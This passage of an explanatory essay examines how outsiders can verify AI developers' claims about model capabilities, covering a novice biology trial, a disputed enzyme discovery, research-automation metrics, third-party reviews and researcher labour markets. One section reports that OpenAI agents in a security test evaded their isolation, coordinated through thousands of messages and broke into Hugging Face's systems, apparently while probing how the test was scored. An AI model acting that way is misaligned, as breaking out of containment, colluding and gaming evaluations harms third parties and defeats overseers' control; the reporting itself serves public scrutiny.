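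False alarms matter because real flaws are rare. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, a small model that flags 90% of the faulty functions and 20% of the sound ones would find nine flaws but also flag 1,998 sound functions. Somebody would have to examine about 220 alerts for each real flaw found. A test on the ten faulty functions alone would show the 90% detection rate but not the false alarms.

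Whoever makes the comparison may also have a commercial interest in the result. A company that sells security software built on small, cheap models gains customers if such models appear to match Mythos Preview, and Anthropic gains if they appear not to. Either could choose the amount of help that favours its side. But the code and the models other than Mythos Preview are public, so a sceptic can repeat the comparison with less help.

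### A trial with 153 novices

Developers and governments worry that a chatbot could teach a novice to make a dangerous virus. Models do very well on written biology tests, but these tests can't show whether the models' advice would help a beginner do lab work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question, which the researchers describe as the largest and longest of its kind.

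Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that might have blocked some answers. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, for a total of about 22,600 hours.

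The participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using chatbots, but no biology lessons. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks stood in for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a modified virus carrying a fluorescent marker. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

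Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbots made no detectable difference on this measure. The researchers had registered it as their main outcome before the trial started, so they couldn't switch to a more striking one afterwards.

But only nine people in the trial succeeded, too few to detect much. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6%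 to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

The other measurements slightly favour the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

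To use more of this information, the researchers combined all five tasks, including a preliminary one on measuring liquids and a final one on measuring RNA, in a single statistical model. They estimated that chatbots make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The researchers chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it is suggestive rather than confirmatory, but it uses far more data than the nine completions alone. Mid-2025 models most likely provide a modest benefit, and a very large one on the average task is unlikely.

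The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provided some of the money. Its members would probably have liked a null result, and it had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. The registered outcome and the blind assessment are better safeguards, because they would have made it hard for anyone to distort the main result.

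### Why the trial does not settle claims about newer models

The models changed during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, nearly six months after that session, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer that cites the trial in 2026 to show that its new model is harmless is therefore citing evidence about different models.

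Whether a newer model would do better depends on what held the novices back. In the DNA assembly task, the chatbots often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Later models may make fewer such mistakes, and Hong and colleagues mention a specialised biology tool, Biomni Lab, that is meant to reduce them. But people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from text, and improving the chatbots' written advice wouldn't change that.

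The novices may also have used the models badly. Two in five people in the chatbot group never uploaded a picture. But the people who used chatbots most were no more successful at cell culture than the rest, so extra use alone doesn't seem to help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since more skilled users or better software around the models could change them.

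Researchers could answer part of the question cheaply by taking the participants' questions about DNA assembly from the trial's chat logs, putting them to a 2026 model, and having specialists mark the replies. If the new model made the same mistakes, there would be little reason to expect novices to do better on that task. If it got everything right, it would still take another trial to find out whether a novice could act on the advice.

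### The enzyme that two groups say they found

An announcement of a laboratory discovery can make claims about both the biology and the AI's role in finding it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* described a system found in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene, and a row of repeated stretches of DNA resembling the one in CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and said that Claude had discovered it autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

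The DNA pattern can be checked without a costly experiment. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that the genome of one of the viruses, MarsHill, was published in 2021, so any specialist can look for the repeats in it. The 2021 paper identified the enzyme and proposed that an RNA went with it, but did not describe the repeats or the partner gene. In the same week as Anthropic's announcement, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar rows of repeats beside another family of enzymes, which makes it more plausible that the pattern is a real feature of nature.

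Finding out what the system does is much more expensive. Anthropic's own preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), reports that the repeats are highly active during infection and appear as separate pieces of RNA. But Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that researchers still have to show that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, and that the virus benefits from the system. When Anthropic updated its page on 28 October, it still listed the function as unknown.

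Outside experts were interested but cautious. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing who reviewed the preprint, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were very interesting but preliminary and didn't demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written on X that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. So far, that suspicion rests mostly on the resemblance to CRISPR and a few similar systems, though it may turn out to be right.

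Within days of Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Insider, a Russian news site relaying The New York Times, reported in *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* that he first found them in 2022. His group had identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI located. The group had published none of this. Mestre told CNN, in remarks relayed by Scripps News, that it was "essentially the same finding".

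Mestre had also discussed the work with Claude, uploading drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes over three years of heavy use. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on the drafts, which raises the question in the headline of The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

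Mestre's complaint makes the biology more credible. If people in Copenhagen recognised the same system years earlier, Claude is unlikely to have hallucinated it. A wholly separate experiment would provide stronger support, because both groups relied on the same 2022 data and would share any fault in them. Dated drafts of Mestre's thesis could show what he knew and when, but Anthropic's statement about publications could be true even if he was years ahead.

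The claim about Claude's independence needs other evidence. Anthropic reports in its preprint that 949 agent sessions searched 1.9 billion groups of proteins in about 21 hours, and that the transcripts show an agent reading the raw DNA and noticing the repeats by itself. The agents narrowed the search to 20 promising candidates before people took over. Anthropic's scientists chose what kind of enzyme to look for and did all the laboratory work.

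Anthropic also tried to repeat its own discovery and, to its credit, published the result. Exame's *Claude descobre ferramenta inédita para modificar o DNA* (2026) reports that the company ran the whole search ten more times with the same instruction. All ten searches missed ART, because no agent examined the relevant stretch of DNA again. If the true success rate were above about 26%, ten misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. So the first search was probably lucky, at least for this system.

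Claude did far better when people showed it where to look. Anthropic gave seven of its models the relevant DNA directly, and the four most capable noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the same data came in files with a set of analysis tools, the rate fell as low as 32% for one model. In 39% of those attempts, that model never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. The same gap between recognising something and finding it makes comparisons with smaller models tricky in computer security.

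These tests are also weak evidence against Mestre's worry. A model that had learned from his drafts where to look would probably have returned to the same place in at least some of the ten searches. Several models could also spot the repeats when given the DNA, so Claude didn't need inside knowledge to notice them. But the drafts could still have made an agent more likely to consider the repeats important. Outsiders could ask the model about the enzyme family without showing it any DNA, a test similar to the one OpenAI ran with the SWE-bench problems. A suspiciously detailed answer would support Mestre's worry, though the lack of one would prove little. Only Anthropic's training records could settle the question.

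### What money, time and permission could settle

| Claim | Who could test it | Time taken | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview can attack networks | Evaluators with access from Anthropic | Two rounds within about five weeks of the announcement | It can take over a weakly defended practice network; well-defended ones are untested |
| Chatbots help novices in the laboratory | Anyone with a laboratory, volunteers and funds | Eight weeks of sessions, then nearly six months to publication | Mid-2025 models probably gave modest help; later models are untested |
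| ART is a real biological system | Any specialist for the DNA pattern; a laboratory for its function | Days for outside support; no known function after five weeks | The pattern has support from outside Anthropic |
| Claude found ART on its own | Anthropic, which holds the records | Still in dispute | Claude can recognise the repeats but rarely finds them |

The most expensive of these tests was more conclusive than at least one cheaper test. With more money, researchers could repeat the novice trial with 500 people, and no developer could stop them from using public models. Testing whether Claude had seen Mestre's drafts might take only a few days of searching files, but outsiders can't buy access to them.

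A test is also easier to repeat when testers can reuse their equipment. The AI Security Institute built its practice networks once and could run a new version of Mythos on them about a month later. Hong and colleagues would have to start again with new volunteers, because the original ones now have eight weeks of laboratory experience. Practice networks also become less useful once several models can finish them, because testers can no longer tell which model is best. The institute plans to build harder networks with active defenders and to track how AI tools perform on real systems.

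## Can outsiders check claims that AI is speeding up the developers' own research?

A developer that says AI has doubled the speed of its research is comparing what its staff achieved with what they would have achieved without AI, and nobody can observe the latter. The laboratory trial with novices included a group that worked without chatbots, but there is no identical developer working without AI to use as a comparison.

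Outsiders can't easily observe what a developer's staff achieved, because the company holds the logs and often the models. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". These releases can be inconsistent. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

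### What do the developers count?

Anthropic has published the most figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase in May. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines that go into production and that its software can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. (Its leaders have quoted 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.)

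The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much faster engineers work. As a measure of speed, Anthropic reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The two figures are slightly hard to reconcile, because if Claude wrote 80% of an output eight times as large, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more code by hand than before, so that 20% probably includes a lot of code that no person wrote.

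Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even with a correct figure for coding, outsiders would know little about the pace of research as a whole. Suppose engineers spent half their time writing code and now write it eight times as fast. The same work would take 0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56 of the time it used to, so they would be about 1.8 times as fast overall. If coding took no time, they would still be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has already run into it because people can't review code as quickly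 as Claude produces it.

Two of Anthropic's other measurements are closer to ordinary tests. In one, Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the original program was and doesn't measure a speed-up in real training. Outsiders could repeat this test if they had the program and access to the models.

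The other measurement concerns judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge favored the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This second result, which Anthropic put in a footnote, is essential for interpreting the first, because the first covers only moments when the researcher did badly.

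### Who decides that Claude "leads"?

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

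So about two thirds of the work was at AL3, just below the level that counts as leading. Whether a researcher gave "close direction" or a "general instruction" is often a matter of opinion, and Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If a more generous rater moved a quarter of the AL3 work up one level, the 26% would become about 42%, and a stricter rater could just as easily lower it.

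The rise since February is more believable than the exact level, provided that the same rater applied the same standard in both months. Part of the rise could still come from the records, because an agent leaves a trace of everything it does, while a researcher who solves a problem on a walk may never write about it. Claude's share also depends on whether one counts tasks or hours. If Claude leads ten one-hour repairs and a person leads one 90-hour project, Claude leads 91% of the tasks but only 10% of the hours.

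Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders could help address this by rating a random sample of the same records by hand. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor key metrics, which may make such a check possible.

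### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. The definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may need, so it's hard to say what result would have shown that OpenAI had missed its goal. Chaudhury found the same fault in many published claims.

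OpenAI's best-known figure is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. OpenAI added up how long all its agents ran and divided the total into eight-hour days. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to this total as one that succeeds. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly observes that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

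The success rates are more informative. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and found that success generally rose between January and July, including on harder tasks. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often in those cases, the published rates are too high. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't contradict the claim, because the definition allows human direction, but it may cast doubt on how much time the AI intern saves.

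OpenAI is fairly candid about the limits of its data. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures might suggest, because the tasks that agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time. Its staff post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. These changes suggest that agents solve everyday problems, though they don't show how much faster the research goes.

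### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that no developer had chosen. Most earlier tests had asked agents to improve a fixed score, such as the speed of a program. A few groups had instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. Two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

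Their alternative is the "shadow evaluation". They took one central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model differ from the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if they were reviewing for the conference.

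They rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had reviewed the literature well, repaired their own computing set-ups and run hundreds of experiments, with human help only for one software fault. They had also begun with sensible ideas that resembled the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried several detectors without success and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, a conclusion one author called a "huge leap".

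AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, but both agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own programming tool, to check whether their software had held Claude back. Sol made most of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

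Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. However, the grades were not close to acceptance, and the team had underestimated the agents in some respects. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The reviews are public, so other specialists can judge whether they were fair.

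The result counts against the idea that a company could hand over a whole project and wait for the findings. It doesn't refute Anthropic's 26% figure or OpenAI's intern claim, because both companies say that people still choose what to work on, the step at which the agents failed. The result applies only to models that outsiders could use. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't properly test Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited what the model could do in frontier AI research. Anthropic's own staff may have had no such limits.

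### From unexplained scores to a reasoned case

Developers also make the opposite kind of claim, that a model is not yet good enough at research, biology or hacking to be dangerous. The main complaint about their evaluation reports in 2025 was that developers published scores without explaining why the scores supported this conclusion. OpenAI, for example, said its models weren't dangerous at hacking because they didn't do well enough on professional-level exercises. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of those exercises, and OpenAI didn't say what score would count as dangerous.

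Critics also suspected that the developers hadn't tried hard enough to get good results. Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, on some of the research-engineering problems in METR's RE-Bench test. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic replied in its report that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, which may be true, but readers needed to know why. Google DeepMind more usefully recalculated its score on its only test of AI research, counting several attempts per task instead of one, which raised the score from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

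Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. According to the report, none of the employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

METR checked this argument with access that other outsiders didn't have. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic shared the survey questions, some results of its monitoring for signs of faster progress, an internal review of the report, and details of how it had followed up on the answers. For an earlier review, Anthropic had also shown METR five redacted passages and answered more than two dozen questions.

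Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was weaker evidence than it had sounded. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have counted as not believing it. Anthropic asked only the five employees who had first given a higher answer to clarify what they meant, which could have biased the results. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short, so the claim that no participant believed it could do the job was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and asked in one table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

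METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, although it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". It relied largely on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. Readers who saw only that an outside body had agreed would not know that it had rejected Anthropic's argument.

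METR couldn't confirm everything. It saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, and it lacked the expertise in biology and computer security to judge whether AI research would be automated before more dangerous fields. A survey about replacing entry-level staff also doesn't rule out a model that speeds up AI research enormously without automating all of it. METR noted that a model could do this by, for example, running every experiment while people chose the direction.

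The review was also slow compared with the pace of new models. METR started on 6 March and delivered the review on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review doesn't cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. METR takes no payment for such work, but it depends on developers for access. METR partnered with a developer on 12 of the 15 model evaluations it lists. The other three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models.

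### What can internal records prove?

Outsiders can learn a lot when they do see detailed records, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a computer security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

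Investigators could count figures like these from records of the agents' activity, so nobody needs to trust an employee's memory for them. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so we don't have to rely on OpenAI to know that it happened. METR was more careful about motive, saying that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. This is METR's interpretation of what the agents wrote, and another reader of the same records might disagree.

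Equally good records would help outsiders check Anthropic's index by showing which tasks Claude completed and how often somebody corrected it. Logs can show what happened in the incident, but to measure whether AI sped up research, outsiders would also need to know how long the tasks would have taken without it, which logs don't show.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

The worry behind all these figures is that better models will speed up research, which will produce better models still sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are at universities. Their condition is that three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

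return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient if a model of a given ability takes less computing power to train. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and put the third quantity at about 6.5. The condition is 1 × gain × 6.5 > 1, so each point of capability must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

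With these numbers, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points of capability. To triple efficiency again in the same time, the company needs about three times the research effort. If each point increased research effort by 15%, seven points would roughly triple it, and the loop could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain since the arrival of coding agents has been around 9% per point, at which seven points would less than double research effort. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

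This is the best outside estimate of the three quantities together, but it is very sensitive to its inputs. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and nothing else changes, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge great uncertainty in both their data and their model.

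The 9% also depends on gains in engineers' productivity, and much of the evidence for those gains is self-reported. Suppose that models had gained 15 points since coding agents appeared. If research staff had become four times as productive, their productivity would have risen by between 9% and 10% per point. If their productivity had only doubled, the increase would have been under 5% per point. Any errors in the developers' own surveys would therefore affect an outside calculation based on them.

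Even a self-sustaining loop might not improve everything. Models could become much better at making algorithms efficient, where a computer can quickly check the result, without becoming much better at other work. Progress could also come in a spurt that ends when the parts of research AI can't improve hold back the rest.

Developers could easily collect most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They found no public figures for spending on running models to do research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that share could still be small if it started near zero.

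They also suggest experiments. A developer could randomly give some research teams more staff or computing power and compare the results, though this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead would cost less. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, but their answers would be guesses, like those of the 16 employees. A randomised trial would at least have a comparison group, and an outsider could check who was in it.

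## How many qualified experts work outside the developers, and does it matter?

An outsider checking such a trial would need to know AI research well enough to notice an unfair comparison. Most AI researchers in the United States work outside universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched published papers with confidential employment records from the US Census Bureau to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

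This doesn't mean that developers employ two thirds of the experts. Akcigit and colleagues count people as AI researchers if they publish mostly on AI or a neighbouring subject, and count every employer other than a university, college or similar school as "industry". A bank would count as industry, and so would a non-profit that tests AI models. Researchers increasingly left universities, mainly for companies with at least 1,000 employees that were at least 20 years old, which describes Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

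### Where do new researchers go?

In 2004 about 21% of new AI doctorates in North America went into industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has counts for the United States and Canada from 2010 onwards:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
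| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

By Stanford HAI's counts, the number of graduates going to industry has stayed flat since 2022, but the share has fallen by 12 percentage points because universities took on most of the additional graduates. In its summary, Stanford HAI describes the share, rather than the number, as flat. It argues that the trend challenges the common story of a "brain drain" from universities.

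The counts are evidence against that story for first jobs, but many people leave academia later. Akcigit and colleagues found that moves from universities to industry accelerated around 2017, mostly among young researchers, so some of the 145 people who chose academia in 2024 will probably leave within a few years.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used online professional profiles to follow about 150,000 computer scientists. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhD graduates working in academia three years after graduation fell from around 61% to 47%. The share working for one of six large technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%. About 42% were therefore in neither group by 2020, though some of them surely worked for developers that aren't on the list.

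The researchers who leave universities tend to be the ones whose judgment would carry the most weight. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), finds that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to move to industry. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with an average number of citations. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders quote this figure from the paper in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, published on Schneier on Security. The ratio compares two very different groups and doesn't show how many people move. For example, if one in 1,000 of the veterans left each year, one in ten of the highly cited younger researchers would.

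Companies also seem to use academic success to decide whom to hire. Miserocchi and colleagues compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with authors whose papers it rejected despite similar referee ratings. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Some of the acceptance decisions were nearly random, so the companies were responding partly to the acceptance itself.

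Pay is an obvious reason to leave academia for industry. Akcigit and colleagues report that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in academia. In 2001 the figures were $595,000 and $301,000 (all in 2015 dollars), so the gap grew about fivefold. These figures predate Meta's reported offer to one researcher of $250 million over four years.

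### Knowing AI and knowing how to test it

A doctorate in AI doesn't qualify someone to test a frontier model. A tester has to build a harness, get the model's best performance, notice when it cheats, and know enough statistics to interpret the score. Someone who has spent ten years on computer vision may have done none of this. Far fewer than 42,000 people have this experience.

The British government's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. That is a large team for this kind of work, but nearly three times as many new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2024. Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, so one developer's research staff is at least comparable in size to the institute's.

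Many capability claims can be checked without an AI specialist. People who knew Lean and number theory checked the Riemann proof. The trial with novices needed a laboratory, and the experts who commented on Anthropic's enzyme were biologists. Most mathematicians and biologists don't work for AI developers, so there are plenty of qualified outsiders for claims like these. People who can test a model's abilities in general are scarce, particularly in a specialised subject such as virology.

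Experts can also do little without access to the systems they want to test. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report in early 2026 and see the models' reasoning and other evidence that isn't public. A professor with the same skills but no such agreement could have tested only the products on sale. Kirgis and colleagues were in roughly this position when they tried to test how well agents do research.

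The line between testers and developers is also blurred. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It would be hard to recruit people with this experience who had never worked for a developer. Some testers come straight from universities, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions hiring researchers out of top doctoral programmes. Under Akcigit and colleagues' definition, a researcher who left a university for METR would count as a loss to industry, even though the move would increase the number of independent testers.

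### How can a job affect what an expert says?

An employee of a developer may own shares in it. Suppose a Larkfield researcher has shares worth $3 million. If investors came to believe that the company's model could do research mathematics, and valued the company 2% higher as a result, she would gain $60,000. Even without lying, she may be influenced by this to look harder for mistakes in a bad result than in a good one.

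Employment can also stop people from speaking at all. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, write that scientists at technology companies generally sign extensive confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. Researchers dislike these restrictions. Schneier and Sanders cite studies in which industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it.

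Researchers publish much less after moving to industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that those who left academia for good wrote 65% fewer papers a year and took out over six times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six large companies with people who took posts leading to permanent university jobs. Five years later, the company group's output had fallen by about 57% relative to the university group's, and its output of AI papers by about 46%. They estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result. The true number could be lower, because some researchers may have published unusually fast just before they moved to get hired. The people who moved also produced more of the most cited AI papers than before, so companies don't keep all their best work secret.

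Because of this silence, university researchers still write most of the open literature. Industry employed 68% of the researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' data by 2019 but accounted for only 32% of the papers. Academics published about four and a half times as much per head. Anyone who judges the state of the field from published papers is therefore relying mostly on work by people who may never have worked with the strongest models.

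### Honest studies and misleading records

A company can mislead the public by publishing only some of its studies, even if it falsifies nothing. Suppose Larkfield runs ten trials of whether its model speeds up programmers, the model makes no difference, and each trial has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The best of the ten will on average show a speed-up of about 15%, and Larkfield could publish that trial alone without misreporting any number.

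Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with a study by Facebook employees, in which they reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts. The bans came during a 2020 surge in hate speech that was also subsiding on other platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, although the company must have tried several. Outsiders can't tell whether this was the first attempt or just the first that looked successful. Tao likewise complained that AI developers rarely disclose their models' failures in mathematics.

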